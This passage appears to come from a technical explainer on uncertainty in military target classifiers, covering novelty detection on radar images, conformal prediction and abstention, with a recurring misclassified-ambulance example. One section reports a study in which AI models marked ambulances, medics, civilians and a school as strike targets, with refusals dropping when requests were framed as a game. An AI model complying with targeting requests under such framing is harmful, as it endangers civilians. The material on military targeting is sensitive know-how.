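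A likely explanation is that the rule uses the largest training distance, which tends to grow with the number of images because a larger set is more likely to include a few odd ones. With very few images, the Mahalanobis formula fits them so closely that it gives even a new image of a familiar vehicle a large distance. The detector needs a threshold set on familiar vehicles it has not trained on, as in the earlier procedure with 1,000 spare vehicles, but an army with 15 or 30 images per type has few to spare.

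The scores also become much worse at separating unfamiliar vehicles from known ones when training images are scarce. The nearest-neighbour AUROC fell from 94.6 percent with 1,784 training images to 59.6 percent with 90. Inkawhich's figures for held-out vehicles drop in the same way, although the two studies used different networks and divided the vehicles differently. Detection is therefore likely to be weakest for an army that has just begun to collect images of an opponent's equipment.

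### What the designs leave out

Lee and Kim write that researchers working on unknown radar targets commonly tune the detection threshold on a few test samples, and that the threshold becomes less accurate as the detector meets more unknown types. In their own opening illustration, they use the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on all the test images, known and unknown. A fielded system has no labelled unknown vehicles to tune on, so accuracy figures that depend on such a threshold are a best case.

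Another problem is that tests can give a classifier help it would not have in the field. Inkawhich discusses a rival method for learning from few images that rotated every vehicle to a standard heading before classifying it, probably by reading the heading from MSTAR's records. In the rival method's own results, accuracy fell significantly when the heading was wrong. The method also learned from simulated images made specifically to resemble MSTAR.

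In MSTAR, the held-out vehicles come from the same sensor and the same kind of ground as the known ones, so a detector cannot pass the test just by detecting a different image source, as it could if the unknown images were handwritten digits. But the images also lack the mud, buildings, wrecks and other vehicles that surround a target in war, any of which could trigger a novelty warning on a familiar tank. A false alarm rate measured on MSTAR is therefore probably lower than the rate on a battlefield would be.

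Ten vehicle types are also a small sample of what an operator might see. Inkawhich's random divisions each hold out three of the same ten types, which allows only 120 combinations. The tests on other sensors are no broader. Kim and colleagues' sonar study had only four types of ship, and Rabie and colleagues' improvement on radar pulses came from noisy signals of known types.

### Models without a class list

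A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. It has no fixed list of classes, so it could in principle answer "armoured ambulance" when shown an image of the converted carrier. Whether it answers correctly depends on its training data and on whether the sensor shows the difference.

Researchers have begun to adapt vision-language models to radar. An abstract on ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research papers, describes one that was trained further on MSTAR images with added captions, questions and answers, and that identified fine details of the targets with 98 percent accuracy. The benchmark derives from MSTAR, on which ordinary classifiers also score nearly 100 percent, and the result does not show how the model would describe a type of vehicle absent from its training data.

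Reading a confidence from a vision-language model takes more work than reading one from softmax over four classes. The model writes its answer in small pieces of text and has a softmax value for each piece, so a program can multiply these values to get the probability of the whole answer. In an invented example, the converted ambulance produces these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
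| "Armoured personnel carrier" | 0.40 |
| "APC" | 0.25 |
| "Troop carrier" | 0.15 |
| "Armoured ambulance" | 0.12 |
| All other answers | 0.08 |

The most likely answer has a probability of 0.40, but three answers with the same meaning have a combined probability of 0.80. A program has to group answers by meaning before it can compare their probability with an ordinary classifier's confidence.

A user can also ask the model to state a percentage. The model generates this number as text, and no formula ties it to the probabilities inside the network. The user can instead ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the answers, and count how often each answer appears. If the model answers "personnel carrier" in 24 of 32 runs, its confidence by this method is 0.75.

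All three figures can be compared with accuracy in a reliability diagram, as for any classifier. But the test has to keep the wording of the question fixed, because a different question can change the answers for the same image. A calibration result for one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

### The Vals AI study

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) clearly shows the effect of wording. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, examined whether general-purpose models would refuse to help find targets for a weapon. They tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

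For the drone tests, the researchers built a 3D computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They asked the models to mark targets in almost 200 camera views of the scene. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses to plain requests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79 percent. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances and medical staff, and in one scene around 14 civilians.

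A model asked to box military targets can box an ambulance through either of two mistakes. It may have taken the ambulance for a military vehicle, which is a recognition error like the one in the running example, or it may have recognised the ambulance and boxed it anyway. Better calibration or a novelty detector could help with the first mistake but not the second. The request also leaves the model in effect only two answers, target or not, so a model that could write "ambulance" loses much of the benefit of its open vocabulary.

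Some outputs show correct recognition followed by a harmful answer. In another test, the models reported whether people were visible below an observer drone. After each positive report, a strike followed and the models saw an image of the result. In its written reasoning on one such image, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned people lying on the ground, and it still answered "human below", which was accurate for that image.

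The satellite test most resembles the work of a target classifier. The models received real images of Minab, the Iranian town where missiles struck a school beside a military complex in February 2026. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, says that the imagery was as recent as 2025 and that each model had 32 attempts to identify military objectives. The researchers used a plain request in these attempts, then ran another 32 in which they told the model it was playing a game.

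| Model | Runs that marked the school, plain request | Runs that marked the school, "it's a game" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Three OpenAI models | 0 of 32 each | 9, 11 and 13 of 32 |

An outdated photograph cannot fully explain these errors, because the walls separating the school from the military area had existed for years by 2025. A system that treated Opus 5.5's 32 runs as votes would report the school as a military objective with a confidence of about 0.69.

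The OpenAI models made no marks on the images under one wording of the request, but marked the same images in 28 to 41 percent of runs under the other. The new wording contained no information about the building. Confidence estimated from repeated runs therefore measures how consistently a model answers a particular request, which can change a lot even when the image stays the same.

The 32 runs also repeat one question about one school, and they give only a rough estimate even for that site. With 22 marks in 32 runs, a model's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 82 percent, and with none it could still be as high as 9 percent. The study does not show how often the models would mark schools in general, or how often they would correctly mark military buildings.

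Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the laws of war or performance in real US military workflows. Most of its drone scenes were computer-generated. NDTV reports that the Pentagon can also use versions of some models made for government, which the researchers could not test. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Bloomberg that such uses break its rules and that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Its spokesperson described the study as a test of image recognition, which seems to conflict with Vals AI's description of it as a test of willingness.

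The study gives little reason to read a vision-language model's refusal as the "none of these" answer that ordinary classifiers lack. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked targets in 36 percent of responses to plain requests and in 82 percent after the researchers said the task was a game. When they restyled the battlefield pictures to resemble game graphics, Opus 5.5's refusal rate in one sequence fell from about 90 to about 20 percent. A novelty detector trained on real drone footage should raise more warnings for game graphics, which are less like its training data. The refusals fell instead because they depended on the request's apparent purpose.

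These habits also change between model versions. NDTV reports that Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of its satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44 to 13 percent. The researchers link Anthropic's shift to a new version of the document that sets out how Claude should behave, but comparing released models cannot separate its effect from those of other training changes. An army that measures a model's error rate on its own images would have to do so again after each update.

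## Conformal prediction: label sets with a stated error rate

An army that measures a classifier's errors on its own labelled images can use the same images to choose an error rate in advance. Conformal prediction does this by replacing the single label with a prediction set, which may hold one label, several or none. The user picks an error rate, say 5 percent, and the method makes the sets large enough that at least 95 percent of them contain the true label. The share that contain it is called the coverage.

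*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, so an army could apply it to a classifier it bought and cannot inspect.

### From 99 vehicles to a cut-off

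*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction, step by step. Engineers set aside labelled vehicles that the classifier did not train on, 99 in this example. They run the classifier on each one and compute a score, which is one minus the softmax value of the true label, so a high score means that the classifier did badly. A truck that gets 0.98 for "truck" scores 0.02, and a personnel carrier that gets only 0.30 for "personnel carrier" scores 0.70.

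The engineers then sort the scores and take the one at position k, where n is the number of vehicles, α is the error rate and the brackets mean rounding up:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95$$

The 95th smallest score is the cut-off q. Suppose it is 0.40. For a new vehicle, the program tries each of the four labels and keeps those that score no more than the cut-off:

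$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q \,\}$$

With q = 0.40, the set contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.60. Softmax values sum to 1, so two labels cannot both reach 0.60, and every set has one label or none. A less accurate classifier would have a higher q and larger sets.

The original, "full" version of the method adds the new vehicle to the training data with each possible label in turn and retrains the model each time. It needs no separate calibration set, but with four classes it requires four training runs per vehicle.

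### Why the lists contain the true label 95 percent of the time

The proof needs only the ranks of the scores. Take the new vehicle's score for its true label and put it among the 99 others. If nothing about the data distinguishes the new vehicle from the rest, its score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label when the new score is no higher than the 95th smallest of the 99, which happens at ranks 1 to 95. That is 95 chances in 100. In general, if no two scores are equal,

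$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This is also why the formula for k uses n + 1. Cutting at the 94th of the 99 scores, about 95 percent of the way through, would give only 94 percent coverage.

The guarantee does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it would hold even if the scores were random noise, but the sets would then be random samples of the labels, averaging about 3.8 of the four.

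Conformal prediction relies on one assumption, exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the 100 vehicles is the same in any order. This holds if someone draws all 100 at random from one collection and calls the last one new. It fails if the 99 were recorded in summer and the new one in snow. It also fails if the 99 are video frames of three trucks and the new vehicle is a fourth truck, because frames of the same truck resemble each other more than they resemble the fourth. MSTAR has this weakness because it has only one physical vehicle for most types.

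Calibrating on simulated images when real ones are scarce also breaks the assumption, unless the simulation closely matches the sensor. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) addresses this problem for software that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation.

### Where the 5 percent of errors can fall

The guarantee is an average over every vehicle that might arrive and every set of 99 examples that the engineers might have collected, so coverage with any one set may be higher or lower. By a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates, true coverage lies between about 91 and 98 percent for nine calibration sets out of ten, and below 91 percent for about one in 20. They recommend around 1,000 examples, which usually gives coverage between 88 and 92 percent for a 90 percent target.

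The errors can also be concentrated in one class. Suppose 950 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, carriers and trucks, and the other 50 are missile launchers. If the label sets always contain the right label for the first group and never for the launchers, coverage is still 95 percent. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) warns that relying on average coverage can lead a method to ignore rare labels almost entirely.

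Calibrating each class separately, with its own cut-off, fixes this. A launcher's set then has at least a 95 percent chance of including "launcher". But each class needs enough examples. At a 5 percent error rate, the minimum is 19, because with fewer the formula for k gives a position beyond the last score. The class then has no cut-off and goes into every set, so an army with only 15 images of a new launcher would see "launcher" in every set. With 25 images, the cut-off is the worst of the 25 scores, so one bad image determines it.

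The macro-coverage paper proposes a compromise that guarantees the average coverage rate across classes, counting each class equally. Four classes with rates of 99, 99, 97 and 85 percent would meet a 95 percent guarantee. A rare class therefore counts for more than it does under marginal coverage, but it can still have lower coverage than the others.

Engineers can do the same for groups that the system can recognise in use. For example, the head-on and side-on vehicles from the calibration section could have separate cut-offs, provided that something other than the classifier reports the viewing angle. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that a guarantee for every individual image would require unlimited data or stronger assumptions about the data.

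### The set for the converted ambulance

The ambulance gets a softmax value of 0.927 for "personnel carrier" and at most 0.046 for any other label. With the cut-off at 0.60, its set contains only "personnel carrier", which an operator would read as the most definite answer the method can give. The 95 percent guarantee does not apply to the ambulance. The proof compares the score of the true label with the 99 others, and the ambulance's true label has no score because it is not on the list. Every possible set, even one with all four labels, therefore omits the true label.

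The operator might still learn something from the size of the set. An empty set means no known class fits well enough, and a large one means several do. The table compares the ambulance with the half-hidden truck, which has softmax values of 0.40 for truck, 0.27 for carrier, 0.24 for tank and 0.10 for launcher.

| Lowest softmax value admitted | Set for the ambulance | Set for the half-hidden truck |
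|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Carrier | Empty |
| 0.20 | Carrier | Truck, carrier, tank |
| 0.04 | Carrier, tank | All four |

At each cut-off, the truck, a known type, looks more unusual than the ambulance. With four classes, the most likely label always has a confidence of at least 0.25, so empty sets disappear once the cut-off admits labels at that level. An operator who demands a very low error rate may therefore lose the empty set as a signal.

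An empty set is more useful when the score measures how well an object fits each class separately. Guan and Tibshirani's *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (2019) introduces BCOPS, a method designed to return an empty set for outliers while including the correct class as often as possible for everything else. It also shows how to estimate what share of outliers a given method detects. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) also treats an empty set as a refusal to predict, and uses the share of outliers that get one as a measure of performance.

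*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) describes a classifier of light spectra from short-lived astronomical events, tested on types that were missing from its training, some of which closely imitate known types. At a 10 percent error rate, 89 percent of spectra from familiar types got a single label, but so did 77.5 percent of spectra from new types. Treating sets with no label or several labels as warnings would have flagged 22.5 percent of the new spectra and 11 percent of the familiar ones.

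At a 20 percent error rate, 40 percent of the spectra from new types got an empty set, which the paper calls a strong sign of an unknown class. But at that rate the method can also miss the true label for a fifth of familiar spectra, and some of those misses may be empty sets too. At a 5 percent error rate, the sets for new types were only somewhat longer than those for familiar types, averaging 1.82 labels against 1.37.

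Set size is also a coarse measure of uncertainty. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) notes that it can take only as many values as there are classes, and that it should mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty when the scores come from softmax. The paper also tests a finer measure called conformal confidence, the coverage level at which a set grows from one label to two. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) combines the sets at all error rates, which recovered information for ranking inputs and detecting shift that a single set size had lost. Measures computed from softmax values still cannot distinguish the ambulance from a real carrier with the same logits.

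### Coverage when conditions change

Exchangeability fails whenever field conditions differ from trial conditions, even if every vehicle belongs to a known class. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) tested a 90 percent coverage target on altered versions of ImageNet, and coverage fell short in nearly every case. With a smaller network and the simple score used above, even the mildest level of every distortion type pushed coverage below 90 percent. Larger transformers with a different score kept coverage within a few points of the target up to the third level of distortion on most datasets.

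Another score adds up the softmax values from the most likely label downwards until it reaches the true one. With a cut-off of 0.95, the ambulance's set becomes "carrier, tank", because the top label's 0.927 is below the cut-off. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) found that this score met or nearly met the target on shifted images for all the pretrained models it tested, but only by including many more labels. Simpler scores often fell short. In the ImageNet tests of 2023, the same score often produced impractically large sets. With a four-class classifier, the equivalent would be a screen that lists all four classes for most vehicles in fog, which would at least make the problem visible.

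Opponents may alter inputs on purpose. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes calibrating on deliberately altered images. With a 90 percent target and a suitable strength of alteration, coverage stays around 87 to 93 percent over a wider range of attacks. Engineers have to guess what kind of attack to prepare for.

#### Weighting the calibration examples

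If the mix of inputs has changed in a known way, engineers can give more weight to calibration vehicles that resemble those in the field. The weight is the likelihood ratio, how common such an input is in the field divided by how common it was in the trial:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{field}}(x)}{P_{\text{trial}}(x)}$$

Suppose that one vehicle in ten faced the sensor head-on in the trial, including 10 of the 99 calibration vehicles, and that half do so in the field. The weights are then 5 for head-on and 0.56 for side-on vehicles, so each head-on vehicle counts nine times as much as a side-on one. The cut-off is the lowest score at or below which at least 95 percent of the total weight lies, where the total includes the new vehicle's weight. If the highest of the 99 scores belongs to a head-on vehicle, the cut-off moves from the 95th score to the highest, and the label sets get longer.

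*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced the method and a weaker condition, weighted exchangeability, under which it works. The method needs the right ratio and calibration examples of every condition in the field, so it cannot correct for fog if no calibration vehicle stood in fog. Weighting also reduces precision. By a standard formula, the 99 unequally weighted vehicles are equivalent to only about 36 equally weighted ones. The method also assumes the right label for each image has not changed, so it does not help with new classes.

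#### Updating from feedback

When nobody knows how conditions have changed, the system can learn from its own misses. Gibbs and Candès proposed a method of this kind, which *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) summarises as using the past rate of misses to adjust the target for the next step. In its standard form, the program changes the working error rate α<sub>t</sub> after each vehicle:

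$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here m<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers the working error rate by 0.019, which enlarges the next sets, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every 19 successes.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) tested refined versions on images that became distorted suddenly or gradually. Two of the versions stayed closest to the 90 percent target in both cases. A simpler alternative is to recalibrate on a moving window of recent examples, which Angelopoulos and Bates demonstrate on temperature forecasts.

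All these methods need the true label soon after each prediction. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but a drone crew may never find out what a burnt-out vehicle was, and the vehicles whose type is confirmed are unlikely to be a fair sample of those the sensor saw. A novel object, such as an ambulance, always counts as a miss because no set of known labels can cover it, and each miss enlarges the sets for all later vehicles. If more than 5 percent of the vehicles are novel, the program ends up listing all four labels for every vehicle and still exceeds its target error rate.

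### Several looks at one target

Researchers have tried prediction sets on radar data and in target recognition, and some recent work uses moving sensors. In *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (2026), a vehicle approaches a group of candidate targets and delays choosing one while it gathers more measurements and updates a conformal set of the possible targets. At each moment, this set contains the true target with the stated probability.

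The paper shows that the guarantee does not automatically carry over to the remaining candidates if a candidate is crossed off once any look excludes it, because one early mistake removes the true target permanently. If each of ten looks had a 5 percent chance of wrongly excluding the true target, and the mistakes were independent, the target would have a 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent, chance of surviving all ten. Mistakes about the same vehicle tend to occur together, so the real figure is probably higher, but the stated guarantee no longer covers it. The paper therefore uses the narrowed list only to keep the route planning workable. The method also assumes that the true target is among the candidates.

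*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies prediction sets to small collections of aerial images and argues that high-stakes uses require thorough, realistic tests of the methods.

### A label for types nobody has seen

Xie and colleagues calculate how much new classes can reduce coverage. If P(new) is the probability that the next object belongs to an unseen class, ordinary conformal sets have a coverage of at least 1 − α − P(new) and at most 1 − P(new). In the field example from the first section, 1,000 familiar vehicles came with 200 converted ambulances. If 950 of the familiar vehicles get a correct set and none of the ambulances does, coverage is 950 out of 1,200, or 79 percent.

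Their remedy adds an extra label, the "joker", which stands for every unseen type. A set that contains it counts as correct for a new object. Adding it to every set would be safe and useless, so the method leaves it out when a test gives enough evidence that the object is of a known type. In its simplest form, the test uses only M<sub>1</sub>, the number of types that appear exactly once among the n labelled examples:

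$$\psi = \frac{M_1 + 1}{n+1}$$

This resembles a classic estimate from ecology, in which the share of sightings that are of species seen only once indicates how likely the next animal is to be a new species. Suppose a scout unit records and identifies 99 vehicles and sees five types only once each. Then ψ is 0.06. If the engineers have reserved 0.02 of the error rate for this test, 0.06 is too high to rule out a new type, so the joker goes into every set.

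A better version also uses the images, counting only the one-off vehicles that look at least as typical as the new one. For an ordinary truck that looks more typical than all five, ψ falls to 0.01 and the test drops the joker. The same would happen to a converted ambulance whose features lie among the carriers. The guarantee still holds on average, because the test can wrongly drop the joker from a new type for at most 2 percent of all vehicles.

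Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a coverage target of 80 percent and between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled images. When there were few labelled images, ordinary conformal sets fell short of the target because many test photographs showed people who were not in the labelled data. The sets with a joker still met the target. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the error rate between several tests can make the sets larger than necessary.

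The method still requires exchangeability, so new types must come from the same stream as the old ones and be missing only by chance. This matters more for weapons than for celebrity photographs, because someone chooses which vehicles go into a military training collection. A collection with 25 images of each of four types has no type that appears only once, so ψ is 0.01 and the joker never appears, even if vehicles of other types are common on the road. To use the method, an army would have to label whatever its sensors record, including buses and cranes.

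### Testing for novelty with conformal p-values

Conformal methods can also calibrate a novelty score directly, without labels. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any novelty score s into a p-value, which is small when few familiar objects look as unusual as the new one. For a score that rises with novelty,

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration objects with } s(X_i) \ge s(x)}{n+1}$$

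If two of the 99 familiar vehicles look at least as unusual as the new one, p is 0.03. By the same argument about ranks, a system that flags every object with p ≤ 0.05 will flag at most 5 percent of familiar objects on average. This is a precise version of the earlier procedure, which used spare familiar vehicles to set a threshold.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. It is derived from familiar objects alone, so it doesn't limit how many novel objects the system misses. If 39 of the 99 familiar vehicles look at least as unusual as the ambulance, its p-value is 0.40 and the system treats it as familiar. The conformal step would not raise the detection rate of about 41 percent estimated earlier for held-out MSTAR vehicles.

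Angelopoulos and Bates show how to combine the two guarantees. The system first flags an input if its novelty score is too high, and otherwise gives a prediction set. Engineers can set the cut-offs for both steps so that, with high probability, the system flags no more than 5 percent of familiar inputs, and at least 90 percent of the remaining familiar inputs get a set containing the true label.

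Like coverage, the false alarm rate is an average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration vehicles and a 5 percent limit, the true rate exceeds 9 percent for about one calibration set in 20. Bates and colleagues offer corrected p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as nine in ten, but they sometimes detect fewer outliers.

They also found that combining p-values can cause too many false alarms. An engineer might combine the p-values of a whole day's vehicles to test whether anything has changed. Fisher's method, a standard way to do this, assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same calibration vehicles. With three times as many test objects as calibration objects, and large numbers of both, a test designed for a 5 percent false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5 percent. An adjusted threshold fixes this.

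The false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged objects that are in fact familiar, may matter more to a crew that has to check each warning. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to conformal p-values, keeps this rate at or below a chosen level on average. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m objects from smallest to largest and flags the objects with the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen level.

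Suppose 1,000 vehicles include ten ambulances and the crew accepts that one flag in ten may be false. To flag just the ten ambulances, the procedure needs a p-value of at most 10/1,000 × 0.1 = 0.001 for each. With 99 calibration vehicles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so it can't flag just those ten. Reaching 0.001 takes at least 999 calibration vehicles, and with exactly 999, each ambulance would have to look more unusual than all of them. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it flags anything, so it suits an analyst reviewing a day's images better than a munition that encounters one vehicle at a time.

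## Abstention: when the classifier should decline to answer

A crew that sees a novelty warning or a set of four labels still has to decide whether to act. Abstention moves part of that decision into the software, which reports either one label or no answer. The idea predates deep networks. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, weighted errors, refusals and correct readings to find the best design for a machine that reads characters.

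### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs C<sub>e</sub>, a refusal costs C<sub>r</sub> and a correct answer costs nothing. If the label has probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p)C<sub>e</sub> on average, and refusing always costs C<sub>r</sub>. Answering is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

The threshold for answering depends only on the ratio of the penalty for refusing to the penalty for an error. If the penalty for refusing is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer when its probability of being correct is above 0.90 and refuse when it is below. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of classes and allows the penalty for refusing to vary between inputs.

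A classifier that was not trained on ambulances may label one "armoured personnel carrier" with a confidence of 0.93. The abstention rule compares the expected loss from an error, 0.07, with the loss from abstaining, 0.10, and accepts the label. The actual loss is 1 because the label is wrong. The rule underestimates the risk because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes and leaves none for an unknown type.

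The rule gives a different answer once the crew counts the ambulances, as in the field example from the first section.

| Vehicles reported at 0.93 | Cost of answering all | Cost of refusing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar | 70 | 100 |
| 1,000 familiar and 200 ambulances | 270 | 120 |

Abstaining has a lower expected loss than answering when novel objects make up more than about 3 percent of these reports. The classifier cannot estimate that share, but a patrol that has watched the road might be able to.

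Softmax values are only estimates, even when every input belongs to a known class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if "launcher" reports are usually overconfident, they need a higher threshold than "truck" reports. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule doesn't need every probability to be accurate. With a threshold of 0.80, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Engineers can therefore concentrate on calibration near the threshold.

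*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) adds that the error rate can be calculated from how the refusal rate changes with the threshold. If lowering the threshold from 0.91 to 0.90 makes the classifier answer for 100 more vehicles, nine or ten of those answers should be wrong. Engineers can add up these expected errors across thresholds without knowing any true labels, but the total is reliable only if the confidence is calibrated. In the earlier fog example, the method would predict 150 errors per 1,000 vehicles in both clear weather and fog, but the classifier made 200 in clear weather and 380 in fog.

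### Errors against answer rate

Selective classification studies the tradeoff between errors and refusals without assigning a penalty to either. A selective classifier answers only if its score for an input reaches a threshold, and its answer rate is the share of inputs it answers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares the cost-based approach with two others, one that limits the error rate and answers as many inputs as possible, and one that sets a minimum answer rate and makes as few errors as possible. A commander who cannot say how many escaped launchers are as bad as one destroyed ambulance can still set a maximum error rate.

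The table uses the earlier invented calibration test, in which the classifier labels 600 vehicles with confidence 0.95 and 400 with confidence 0.70. It compares the classifier's accuracy on the vehicles it answers with the accuracy under a perfect ranking, where the classifier withholds every wrong label before any right one. When the classifier answers between 60 and 100 percent of vehicles, it chooses at random which of the 0.70 group to answer.

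| Answer rate | Accuracy among answered | With perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 80% | 83.8% | 100% |
| 90% | 81.7% | 88.9% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap between the two accuracy columns to five sources: ambiguous inputs, a network too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and dataset shift.

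Recalibration does little to improve how a classifier ranks vehicles by confidence. If a correction keeps all confidences in the same order, the classifier declines the same vehicles at any given answer rate. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly. For example, a vehicle with logits of 2.2, 0, 0 and 0 and another with 2, 1, −10 and −10 have confidences of 0.75 and 0.73 at a temperature of 1, but 0.50 and 0.62 at a temperature of 2. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved ECE in three networks but left the gap between their selective accuracy and that of a perfect ranking largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced it most.

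Recalibration matters more when the threshold is fixed. At a temperature of 2, a classifier using Chow's rule would decline to classify the ambulance and every real carrier with the same logits.

Some methods guarantee a limit on errors among the answered inputs. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that refuses enough inputs to reach a chosen error level with high probability. In a simple version, engineers set a confidence threshold beforehand and test the classifier on labelled vehicles it did not train on. If it answers 299 of them above the threshold and makes no errors, they can state with 95 percent confidence that its error rate above that threshold is at most 1 percent. If they try ten thresholds and keep the best, a conservative correction for trying several raises the required number of error-free answers to 528. *Classification with Reject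 Option* (2025) derives error guarantees from conformal prediction instead. Like coverage guarantees, these no longer hold when the field differs from the test, for example when it includes ambulances and the test did not.

### Deferring to a person

Cases the classifier declines often go to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists as a benefit that people then need to decide only a few cases. But the classifier's low confidence does not show that a person would do better. Learning to defer trains the software to compare the classifier's chance of being right with the person's, using the person's past answers on similar images. The probabilities of a correct label in the table are invented.

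| Vehicle | Classifier | Person | Threshold of 0.90 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in thick fog | 0.55 | 0.50 | Hand over | Keep |
| Half-hidden truck | 0.40 | 0.85 | Hand over | Hand over |
| Carrier in unusual camouflage | 0.92 | 0.99 | Keep | Hand over |

The last column assumes that asking the person counts as 0.05 of an error, so the software hands over a vehicle when the person's chance of being right is more than 0.05 higher than its own. A confidence threshold gets two of the three cases wrong. The estimate of the person's chance depends on whose answers the engineers collected, and a hurried or tired operator may do worse than the training data suggest.

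Learning to defer does not by itself solve the ambulance problem. A person may recognise a red cross at once, but if the training images include no ambulances, the software has no examples from which to learn to hand these cases over.

### Three reasons to abstain

A classifier may have reason to abstain when the input is ambiguous, the conditions are unfamiliar, or the object is of an unknown type. The table shows the result of applying a threshold of 0.90 to one example of each, using figures from earlier sections.

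| Reason | Example | Confidence | Decision | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | Half-hidden truck | 0.40 | Refuse | A view from another side |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Vehicle in fog, from a group where 70% of labels are right | 0.95 | Answer | A sensor that sees through fog |
| Unknown object | Converted ambulance | 0.93 | Answer | A person, or a class for ambulances |

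With a threshold of 0.96, the classifier would decline to answer in all three cases, but also on every clear-weather report at 0.95, and 90 percent of those are correct. As with a single novelty flag, the crew would not be able to tell the three cases apart.

Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection, where the classifier cannot learn the right label for that kind of input, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data. In their account, a filter placed before the classifier typically handles novelty. It works with any classifier and makes the reason for a refusal clear, but it cannot use information about the classifier's mistakes. A rule applied to the classifier's output can catch ambiguity, but its success depends on how reliable the classifier's confidence is. A system with both could report "unlike the training data" or "could be a tank or a truck".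 The filter might still fail to distinguish a foggy image from an image of an ambulance, so a separate measurement of visibility would help.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) argues for the opposite approach, a single rule that refuses all types of likely error. It finds that softmax-based scores are sensitive to the scale of the logits and proposes scores based on margins between the raw logits instead. The simplest margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is 3.0 for the ambulance and 0.4 for the half-hidden truck, so it also makes the ambulance look like the safer answer. One rule is enough if every refusal leads to the same action, but if the crew can look again, change sensors or call someone, it helps them to know why the classifier refused.

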